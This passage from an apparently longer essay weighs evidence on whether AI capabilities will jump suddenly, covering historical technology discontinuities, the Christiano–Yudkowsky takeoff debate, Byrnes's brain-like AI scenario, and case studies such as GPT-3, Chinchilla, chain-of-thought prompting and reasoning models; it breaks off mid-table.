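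*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps equivalent to ten or more years of progress at previous rates, caused by 63 events. Many of these jumps stood out only against short or noisy records. Ten events clearly broke an established trend by a century or more, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such break. On average, these large, clear jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

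Several of the ten owed more to one person's ambition or an unusual demand than to a crowded race:

- The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It existed mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it a good idea, and it lost money for years.
- Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high in the First World War, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time but not worth building until the army wanted to frighten Parisians.
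- The first two transatlantic telegraph cables came eight years apart, mostly for lack of support. One businessman, Cyrus Field, seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable.

The others were the Pyramid of Djoser, the George Washington Bridge, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor. Nuclear weapons were the clearest case of massive investment, and the missile was also a large state project. The superconductor worked at over 90 kelvin, although physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

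Jumps were much more common in side features of a product than in its main performance, according to AI Impacts.

| What the trend measured | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more, per trend | Jumps of 100 years or more, per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Main performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
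| Everything else | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

This fits Christiano's view if people work harder on a product's main purpose than on its side features. But six trends in main performance is a very small sample, and the survey didn't measure how much effort went into each trend. Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps among the open questions.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the neural network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of trend. That is a small jump for ships or bridges, but a large one for this debate. The trend before AlexNet was based on only two years of contest results.

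### Nuclear weapons and flight

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Developing the weapons also took huge resources, as the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

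However, the money came after the discovery. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that a few years before the bomb was used, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible, so nobody had considered the investment and rejected it. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the bomb was already worth building by the time anyone realised it was feasible. More investors in explosives could hardly have made progress more gradual, because the bomb depended on unknown physics.

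The jump looks much smaller when measured by cost. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the wartime bombs, including the cost of the whole project, killed people about as cheaply as firebombing did. By 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100 weapons, nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper. AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. Yudkowsky objected that someone with enough freedom to choose the measure could make even the atomic bomb look like ordinary progress. His objection has some force here, since a tenfold fall in cost within about five years is still very fast.

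Yudkowsky thought the Wright brothers' first aeroplane supported his point as well as the bomb did, because nothing in the earlier history of travel would have let people predict when it would fly. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered, which he thinks is also why so few people were working on them in 1903. By the time they did matter, he said, they were an industry. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the discussion, explained that Christiano expects smooth progress in things many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in the height reached by a flying machine. She added that, on his view, AI has already passed the stage equivalent to the first flight.

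The later history of flight partly supports him. Between 1903 and 1976, record airspeeds had only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. But passenger ships had been getting steadily faster for about eighty years when the first non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1919, made the crossing about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Competition between shipping lines kept ships improving smoothly, but it didn't prevent a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

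Grace explains that aircraft had been gaining speed and range for years, but their speed didn't matter on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles. At about 30 miles an hour, the Wright brothers' machine would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903. Someone could have seen the jump coming by following aircraft, but not by following only ships. Similarly, a smooth trend in today's leading AI method is weak evidence about a different method that is improving faster but isn't yet good enough to compete.

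Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion, doubted that bridges and ships are relevant to AI at all. He argued that the usefulness of a technology's first version depends on its physical properties, and that the history of bridges doesn't affect whether an efficient algorithm for human-level reasoning exists. Cotra answered that the survey measures more generally how often someone finds a large improvement when people are already trying hard. The survey can therefore set a starting estimate, but specific evidence about AI should count for more.

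### Why benchmark scores may be smoother than the methods behind them

In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt argues that researchers' incentives make jumps smaller. A team wants to report a new record, and once it has one, it has little reason to keep tuning. His example is batch normalisation. When it was introduced, it lowered the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, only from 4.94 to 4.82 per cent, but it later became so important that removing it would have badly harmed the image models of the time.

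If Greenblatt is right about why the team stopped there, it left part of the method's value unused, an overhang that later papers could use up in small steps. Scores would then rise smoothly even though the underlying idea was a large advance. He notes that this happens less when it is easy to beat the record by a wide margin, as it seems to have been with residual networks, another major advance in image recognition. He also warns against assuming that scores will keep rising smoothly when much more money is at stake and researchers have different incentives.

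We can't tell from one example how much of the smoothness comes from this habit, and Greenblatt credits part of it to growing computing power. Despite this habit, a large gain can't stay hidden for long if rivals are free to copy the method and tune it further. A reader replied that many people will still be trying to make even tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology in the period before general AI arrives. Another reader thought that researchers' incentives add points to the curve without making a jump just before general AI any less likely.

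### Who counts as working on the same problem

The claim that crowded fields progress smoothly depends on how one defines a field. When a small startup beats a large software company, a defender of the claim can say that hardly anyone was working on the startup's problem, even though many people were working on software. Similarly, few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many more were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. If a small group builds transformative AI with an unfamiliar method, a defender could say afterwards that few people had been working on that method.

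No jump could then disprove the claim. Testing it requires fixing the field's boundary beforehand, preferably around a purpose that people pay for, such as translating documents or writing software, and counting everyone who pursues that purpose by any method. Progress will tend to look smoother in broad fields than in narrow ones because leaps in one part average out against slow periods elsewhere. This averaging can hide a leap in one narrow skill, which may have far greater consequences than steady progress in all the others.

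Startups are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because the famous ones are the survivors of many attempts. Their success shows that a small team can overtake a large firm, but not that small teams account for most progress.

Christiano accepts that a new method can suddenly become prominent. But he forecasts that transformative AI will come from work with more money behind it than language models had in 2021. This sets a limit in advance, because it concerns spending on the particular method, not on AI as a whole. The forecast would fail if a method with only a few dozen people working on it overtook the leading laboratories at work worth billions of dollars, no matter how many people worked on the rest of AI.

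## Whether a profitable earlier version always exists

A crowded, well-funded field can still make a sudden jump if nothing it builds along the way is worth buying. Yudkowsky argues in his September 2021 debate with Christiano that this often happens. He rejects the idea that a precursor with 95 per cent of a technology should have at least 10 per cent of its impact.

### How steady improvement can produce a threshold

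Yudkowsky thinks there can be a threshold between better technology and more ability, or between more ability and its effects on the world. A system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have far less than 95 per cent of the final system's ability. And even when ability rises steadily, people may have little use for it until it reaches a certain level. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He says the second version, unlike the first, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes.

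Laws and institutions can also create thresholds. Yudkowsky says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time when approval takes years. He thinks small amounts of cleverness mostly bring no economic reward until they add up to enough to get round the rules.

Steady progress can produce a threshold when a job has many steps. Suppose an AI system halves its error rate every year, and a job succeeds only if every step succeeds.

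| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step job | Success on a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 94% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 97% | 73% |

A firm that sells only the long job has almost nothing to offer at first and a usable product three or four years later, while a firm that sells the short job may have customers from the start. So whether the early system is profitable depends on demand for the short job. Even with the long job, investors get a couple of years' warning, because the success rate climbs through 8 and 28 per cent before the product is usable.

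### Amazon and Bitcoin

Yudkowsky asks where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. This is a weak example because online shops compete for the same customers, so Amazon's lead reflects its size and timing as well as its ideas. Amazon itself was the slightly worse version that Christiano's argument requires a few years earlier, when it was a smaller shop that already had customers and investors.

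Bitcoin is a better counterexample. Yudkowsky says nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, which seems right. Earlier digital money, such as e-gold, depended on a central company that the authorities could prosecute. Making e-gold 10 per cent better would not have removed that weakness, so small improvements to it didn't lead to Bitcoin.

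However, Bitcoin's effect grew slowly. It started running in January 2009, and in May 2010 someone paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Investors had years to notice it before it mattered much. Bitcoin shows that a valuable design can lack a close predecessor, but the design was still nearly worthless for a long time.

### Chain reactions and self-improvement

Yudkowsky's clearest example of a threshold is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation.

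Neutrons after n generations = starting neutrons × kⁿ

Suppose a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons. If k is 0.999, about 368 remain after 1,000 generations and practically none after 10,000. If k is 1.001, there are about 2,700 after 1,000 generations and 22 million after 10,000. A 0.2 per cent difference in k separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows until something stops it.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI that improves itself. Progress sustains itself if each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size, but fades without continued human effort if each leads to slightly less than one. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will exist before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but he thinks the mediocre system may come only a month earlier, or even an hour.

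The Chicago pile had a real threshold, but physicists could see it coming by counting neutrons. Below the threshold, a single neutron starts a chain that averages 1 ÷ (1 − k) neutrons in total, where k is the average number of neutrons each one produces in the next generation. That total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The physicists could therefore watch the neutron count climb as they added layers, and predict when the reaction would sustain itself. Measuring only useful power would have given them no warning. Crossing the threshold also had little immediate effect, since the pile first ran at about half a watt.

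The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each generation takes. When k is 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. That would be 58 years if a generation of AI improvements took a month, or 29 days if it took an hour.

Christiano replies that if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do so in a month, and the explosion would have started with that one. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. If people take a year to double AI's abilities, he sees no reason why AI should overtake them only once it can double those abilities in ten seconds.

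As an illustration, Christiano suggests that AI might double the speed of AI research, then double it again in six months, and again in three. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the first three would take 21 months and all the rest would take another three. Even this gradual version would end very quickly, but people would have nearly two years to use and sell the slower systems.

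He assumes that developers raise the growth rate gradually and so pass through the slow stage. His reply fails if one change takes AI from well below the threshold to well above it. In the November discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky imagined a technique that looks like only a 20 per cent improvement when Google publishes it. Another project then uses it to let its AI keep learning as it runs, which had not worked at all before.

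Christiano thinks the size of a jump depends mainly on whether someone builds the first version before or after the point where it would be a very big deal. He expects the first version to come somewhat before that point. He thinks Codex fits this pattern, because its first demonstration was almost useless and later versions could improve from there.

### What the step from chimpanzees to humans shows

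Yudkowsky relies most on human evolution. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95 per cent of the technology in a human brain but not 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. Natural selection added fairly few genes to produce this difference. He infers that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can produce a very wide range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

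Christiano's reply is that evolution, unlike AI developers, wasn't selecting for usefulness. He adds that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much anyone should learn from the leap. Call that probability s. If the explanation is right, a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans is unsurprising, so:

Most that the leap can multiply the odds of a sudden jump in AI = 1 ÷ s

Someone who initially gives a sudden jump a 20 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 4. If s is 50 per cent, the leap can at most double those odds to 1 to 2, or a 33 per cent chance. If s is 10 per cent, the leap can raise the chance to at most 71 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks theories that explain away awkward facts often deserve a low prior. He also complains that Christiano never says what relation between brain design and ability would produce a leap under evolution but smooth progress when developers build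 AI.

Others question whether the human case resembles AI. In his discussion with Christiano and colleagues, Shulman said that the history of human brains offers no strong evidence of a fundamental change in their software. He said larger brains, and gradually stronger selection for thinking, communication and culture, could explain the difference. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that human abilities grew rapidly when culture began to preserve what each generation had learned. It argues that AI training does not waste learning on a comparable scale, so AI has no similar gain to make from preserving it.

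The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, though its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. In a comment on its section *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a reader said that evolution and AI development differ mainly in what they select for. The reader argued that culture did little for an animal's immediate reproductive success, so evolution selected for it only weakly. But culture is very useful, so developers who select for usefulness would pursue it.

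Human evolution shows that a fairly small change in a brain can have enormous consequences, but Yudkowsky and Christiano each rely on further assumptions that don't follow from the fossil record. To infer a sudden jump in AI, Yudkowsky has to assume that AI designs relate to abilities in much the same way as brains do. Christiano has to assume that useful designs exist between the chimpanzee and the human, and that evolution didn't produce them because it wasn't selecting for them.

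### Investors in faster cheetahs

Yudkowsky then asked what would have happened if evolution had been as sensible as a modern investor. In his example, the owner of "Cheetahs Inc." wants faster cheetahs and can copy any feature of any other species. The owner would work on muscles and tendons and envy falcons, but would ignore early humans because they were slow. Humans moved faster than cheetahs only after building machines, and by then their intelligence had transformed nearly everything else.

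On this analogy, a company that wants profitable robots will ignore a laboratory whose general AI still performs poorly as a robot. Investors will fund better versions of existing robots, and until very late, even a market that is working normally will put little money into general AI, the technology that matters most.

Christiano objects that an AI can be valuable for designing robots long before it makes a good robot itself. People are very good at breeding animals, so a cheetah owner who could hire early humans might have had them breed the cheetahs. Natural selection couldn't use early humans this way, but an AI company can use a mediocre general AI for research. He expects such a system to become "spectacularly valuable" for research years before any AI could take over the world. Yudkowsky thinks that by the time AI can replace the human designers, the world is about to end or has already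 ended.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether intelligence is useful early on in physical tasks. Christiano thinks a human brain in an elephant's body, with time to adapt, would beat an ordinary elephant even without tools. Yudkowsky attributes human success against large animals to weapons, and points out how badly an unarmed person does against a chimpanzee. Christiano admits he knows little about animal motor control and could change his mind. If he is right, early general AI would also be good at controlling robots, and the robot company would have good reason to copy it.

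The cheetah argument assumes that investors judge a technology by how well it already does an existing job. This assumption is too strict, because investors often fund new technology through years of losses in the hope of something better. Christiano's answer assumes that AI becomes useful for research well before it becomes dangerous. AI companies already use imperfect language models in their own research, which supports his assumption for language models but is much weaker evidence about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

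### The assumption that the decisive work is mainstream

Christiano accepts that his view depends on the decisive work being mainstream, which he expects it to be. He ranked several fields from most to least neglected, starting with EfficientZero's Atari benchmark and ending with computer vision in 2021, and said that anything close to transformative AI would be far less neglected than computer vision was then.

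He doesn't require the decisive method to be the most profitable way of doing anything. He thinks many people would already be extremely excited if a method like MuZero needed at most four times as much data as the best method for tasks people care about.

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's assumption leaves no room for secrets, meaning things that people could discover but few know. He says that, on Christiano's view, nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path unless someone else had already spent $100 million on it. He thinks many inventions broke that rule. Their inventors worked in a large field but built prototypes away from most of the competition, because that was where the most valuable work was. The first atomic pile, for instance, came from a small part of military research. He allows that AI might instead resemble chip manufacturing, where many firms make small improvements in a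 direction everyone knows, but he doesn't accept this as the default.

Christiano replied that if world-ending AI can appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that, because he thinks regulation and slow adoption would keep most such products from earning so much. This defends his view against the objection but makes it harder to test. If these obstacles limit the profits from sudden advances, the absence of sudden fortunes in the past is little evidence about whether AI capabilities can jump.

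### Byrnes's scenario of a different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes a future in which Christiano's assumption fails. He doesn't think language models will ever lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every area. He expects it to come from a fairly simple learning method like the one he believes the human cortex uses. His evidence that such a method exists is the human brain, which a small genome is enough to specify and which has invented farming, computers and rockets without being redesigned.

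Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that one gaming graphics card could train and run an AI with human-level ability and speed. If so, the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies, so there would be a very large hardware overhang. He also thinks that getting from the first version that seems impressive to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, implies millions of person-years for the same progress. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years in six months, which would leave investors little time to react.

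Byrnes expects that nobody will deploy weaker versions of this AI before it becomes superintelligent. He argues that getting to "relevant at all" is only slightly easier than getting to superintelligence. If so, the sequence of cheaper, profitable systems in Christiano's argument would hardly exist.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, but he doesn't think money guarantees discovery. He notes that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unsolved despite a long-standing $1 million prize, though its solution could turn out to be elegant. Similarly, he says, people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns.

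One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued in a comment that weaker versions would still come first. Researchers would probably get the method working on a huge cluster before they made it efficient enough for a gaming card, and could combine it with language models in the meantime. The reader imagined an early version that needs 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. If developers tripled its efficiency every year, it would take a little over six years to match the brain, and large companies could already be using it by then.

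The same reader used Go to estimate the gap between human and superhuman ability. A strongly superhuman player is better than a skilled one by about 5.5 standard deviations of human players' skill. AlphaZero's results suggest that closing this gap took 30 to 300 times more computing power. But for AI at the level of top human experts, the reader expects a tenfold increase in computing power to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times more computing power, which even a rich developer could not add overnight.

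Another commenter argued that the brain can't be an all-or-nothing design, because evolution had to build it from changes that were each useful. A reader replied that engineers developed the steam engine from simpler machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers copying the brain could be in the same position.

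Byrnes adds that neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on the brain's details, and that developers could quickly use them once they understood the brain's broad outline. That would be an overhang of unused methods, though his critic doubts that this would all happen so fast.

Whether a profitable earlier version exists depends largely on how efficient the first working version is. The brain shows that an efficient method is possible, but not that researchers will find it before they find a wasteful one. New technologies usually start out inefficient, so weaker and more expensive versions seem more likely to come first than a sudden success on one graphics card. But as language models improve, a different kind of AI must be able to do more before anyone pays for it, so it could improve for years without earning anything. Better language models would also reduce the new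 AI's eventual lead over the frontier.

### Money for alternatives to language models

In 2025 and 2026, investors put large sums into laboratories pursuing alternatives to language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta and founded one of them to work on "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings change.

This fits Christiano's expectation that speculative money will reach promising methods before they are profitable. He also sets a fairly low bar for mainstream work, which is that it attracts more money than language models did in 2021. His estimates for language models and semiconductors imply that this was $10 million to $100 million a year. A laboratory that spent $1 billion over five years would average $200 million a year, so the best-funded alternatives probably no longer count as neglected.

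But investors fund laboratories, which have to choose among many methods. A laboratory could spend nearly all its money on one approach while a handful of people elsewhere worked on the decisive one. If Byrnes is right about computing needs, those people wouldn't need large investors. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030.

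Funding doesn't ensure that anyone will sell an early version either. When Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Investors still backed it heavily. Investors hoping for profit can therefore fund years of research at a company that sells no weaker system in the meantime. If such a company succeeded, outsiders would have had no warning from an earlier product.

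## How large improvements go unnoticed in a crowded field

A field can also overlook an improvement that would help as soon as someone tried it, even when many people are searching. How often this happens depends more on how differently the groups search than on how many there are.

### Fifty groups that search like three

Suppose 50 research groups each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a certain improvement in a given year. If they search independently:

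Chance that all 50 miss it = 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5 per cent

Now suppose the groups read the same papers, use the same software and agree about which ideas are hopeless, so that they behave like only three independent groups. The chance that they all miss the improvement is then 0.9³, or 73 per cent.

| Independent searches | Chance of a miss lasting one year | Chance of a miss lasting three years |
|---|---|---|
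| 50 | 0.5% | practically zero |
| 10 | 35% | 4% |
| 3 | 73% | 39% |
| 1 | 90% | 73% |

Adding 50 groups with the same assumptions would not change the chance of a year-long miss, but adding one group that believes in the idea and has a 50 per cent chance of success would cut it from 73 to 36 per cent. It would take six or seven more ordinary groups, all searching independently, to achieve the same reduction.

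Nobody can count a field's independent searches, and the number probably differs between ideas. The model also treats the improvement as fixed in size, but some improvements give larger gains on bigger computers. If the field overlooks one of those for two years while its computers get bigger, the unused gain increases.

### Why a whole field misses the same thing

One reason large improvements go unnoticed is that researchers share the same training and tools. In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and DeepMind each trained their largest language model on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had 175, 178 and 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Three teams working independently would be unlikely to choose the same amount of text for models of such different sizes, so they were probably following the same published advice, which turned out to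 be wrong.

Early failures also discourage people from trying again. If an idea works only in large models, ten teams that test it on small ones will all fail. Their results look like ten pieces of evidence against it but amount to little more than one. A sound idea can also fail because it was tested with bad settings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers long thought SGD, a simple training method, was inherently worse than its rival Adam for modern language models. Researchers later found settings that nearly closed the gap.

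Some tests need more computing than most groups have. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A group with only enough computing for the easy test would have badly underestimated the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A contributor to *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that scarce computing also pushes researchers towards small hand-made adjustments with no lasting value, because they can't run the trial and error that real discoveries need.

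Secrecy has more mixed effects. Before the first reasoning models came out, Patel wrote in *Will scaling work?* that he had asked researchers at the big laboratories why they were so confident that models could learn from their own attempts. They told him that there were plenty of easy improvements left to make but that they couldn't give specifics. Outsiders therefore underestimated how much the laboratories had found. Laboratories that hide their failures also leave rivals to repeat them. But groups that can't see each other's plans can't copy each other's assumptions as easily, which should make their searches more independent.

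### Scaling up language models, 2018 to 2020

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) called its architecture obsolete and dated it to early 2018. He also noted that training it took only about twice as much computing as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. On those figures, a rich laboratory could have trained something similar about two years earlier.

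That date may be too early, because engineers first had to learn how to train such large models without the process breaking down. Patel and Han (2026) suggest in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that research on model design mainly made it possible to use larger amounts of computing.

OpenAI's researchers trained eight models of increasing size on the same mix of text, then tested them on tasks without further training, often with a few worked examples in the prompt. The largest model, GPT-3, got every two-digit addition right, while the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half right. On LAMBADA, a test in which models guess the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86 per cent, compared with a previous best of 68.

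*Are we in an AI overhang?* estimates that the project cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, so it would have taken less than 0.1 per cent of any one of those budgets. A firm that valued success at $1 billion should have tried if it saw even a 1.5 per cent chance of success. These firms had the money, so they must have thought the chance was tiny or success would be worth little.

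Branwen thought that Google's main AI group was too practical to gamble on scale, and that DeepMind expected general AI to need many separately designed parts, like a brain. Only a few people, several of them at OpenAI, believed that simple networks would keep improving as they grew. A comment on *Are we in an AI overhang?* called this belief an extreme fringe theory that turned out to be correct, and suggested that everyone else might have been wrong for good reasons. There is some support for that suggestion, since Branwen himself had thought, judging from other firms' large models, that returns were starting to diminish and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

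Many researchers remained unimpressed after the GPT-3 paper came out. Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that they scoffed that it was wasteful to train such a large model for moderate gains in test scores. Half a year later, the paper had won a best-paper award, and people were saying they had expected it all along. Rivals took 11 to 15 months to match GPT-3's size. Huawei published a 200-billion-parameter Chinese-language model in April 2021, and AI21 Labs released an English-language model that August.

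GPT-3's error in predicting text lay close to the curve that OpenAI had fitted to smaller models and published in January 2020. Anyone who trusted that curve could have forecast the error. The sudden change was in how much computing OpenAI was willing to use for a language model.

### The Chinchilla correction, 2022

The study that produced the curve, by Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI, also contained a serious mistake about how to divide a larger computing budget between model size and training data. For ten times the computing, they recommended about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

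The gap between the two rules widens as computing power grows. With a thousand times the computing power, a developer following OpenAI's rule would train a model about 166 times as large on only six times the data, while one following DeepMind's would use 32 times as much of both.

Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to find the right balance between model size and training data. They then tested their rule at full size with Chinchilla, which used the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent and Gopher 60. Chinchilla's smaller size also made it cheaper to run.

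Researchers could probably have corrected OpenAI's error from the start. Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers traced it to the small size of OpenAI's test models, its failure to count some of their parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Fixing the last two required no new hardware. But the full-size test took nearly twice as much computing as GPT-3, or about $9 million at GPT-3's estimated price.

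Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 computing levels, the better balance was worth 3.7 times as much computing. A common estimate is that methods improve threefold a year, which would make this gain equal to about 14 months of progress. The two rules give similar results at the sizes OpenAI tested, so anyone who checked the old rule on small models would have found that it worked. The waste appeared only in larger training runs and increased with their size.

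Google's PaLM came out in April 2022, too soon to benefit from DeepMind's paper. It had 540 billion parameters but was trained on only 780 billion tokens. By May, Branwen was predicting that standard models would stop getting larger. In February 2023, 11 months after the paper, Meta released LLaMA, a set of much smaller models trained on at least a trillion tokens each. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests.

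### Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published the technique in January 2022. They put eight worked examples before each new question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised PaLM's score from 18 to 57 per cent without any change to the model.

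In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that even the examples were unnecessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models solved 41 per cent of the same problems, up from 10 per cent.

Chain-of-thought prompting needed a capable model and a few dollars of running time, so somebody could have tried it soon after GPT-3 came out in 2020. That summer, players of AI Dungeon, a text game that used GPT-3, noticed that its characters did better at arithmetic when they explained their steps. The gain may have been smaller then, because Wei and Kojima tested newer models. Still, the trick took about a year and a half to become a standard research method.

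Few academics could have properly tested chain-of-thought prompting before Wei's team published its paper. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, and the team found that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps that didn't help. A researcher with only a small model would have concluded that the idea was useless. Once the paper was out, anyone with access to a large model could copy the technique the same day.

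Chain-of-thought prompting also raised the best score on GSM8K by only about two points, much less than the jump from 18 to 57 suggests. The previous best was already 55 per cent, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on similar problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. Two months after the chain-of-thought result, Google researchers raised the score to 74 per cent by having PaLM solve each problem many times and taking the most common answer.

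### Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2024 to 2025

Writing out steps became far more effective once developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train models to do it well. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. It reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, with one attempt at each, while its earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent.

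OpenAI didn't publish the method, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own in January 2025. Its researchers started with a base model and rewarded it only for correct final answers in the right format, without showing it any human solutions. The model's score on the same contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. With additional training, the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8 per cent, just ahead of the 79.2 per cent that DeepSeek reported for o1. Researchers still dispute whether such training adds new abilities or reveals existing ones.

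It is hard to say when the method first became possible. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, but it solved only about 11 per cent of the GSM8K problems. Reinforcement learning may therefore have needed better base models, which existed by 2023. If so, the delay was a year or two, and the large laboratories were already working on the method in private for part of that time.

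DeepSeek later said that the additional training for R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. That figure leaves out failed experiments and staff. Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley said it had reproduced the effect in a simple number game for about $30. But the group used a small base model from late 2024, so its result doesn't show that the discovery would have been as cheap in 2022.

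Rivals copied o1 faster than they had copied GPT-3 or Chinchilla. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1's announcement, and released the full model, R1, two months later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

### How few improvements account for most of the progress

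Four cases can't show how much of AI's overall progress comes from large improvements. To study that, researchers measure algorithmic progress, or how much less computing better methods need to reach the same performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year.

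Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The measured gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the combined improvement over an LSTM was only a factor of 7.9. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

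They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. Projecting this to the computing levels of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360 times. In doublings, it divides as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
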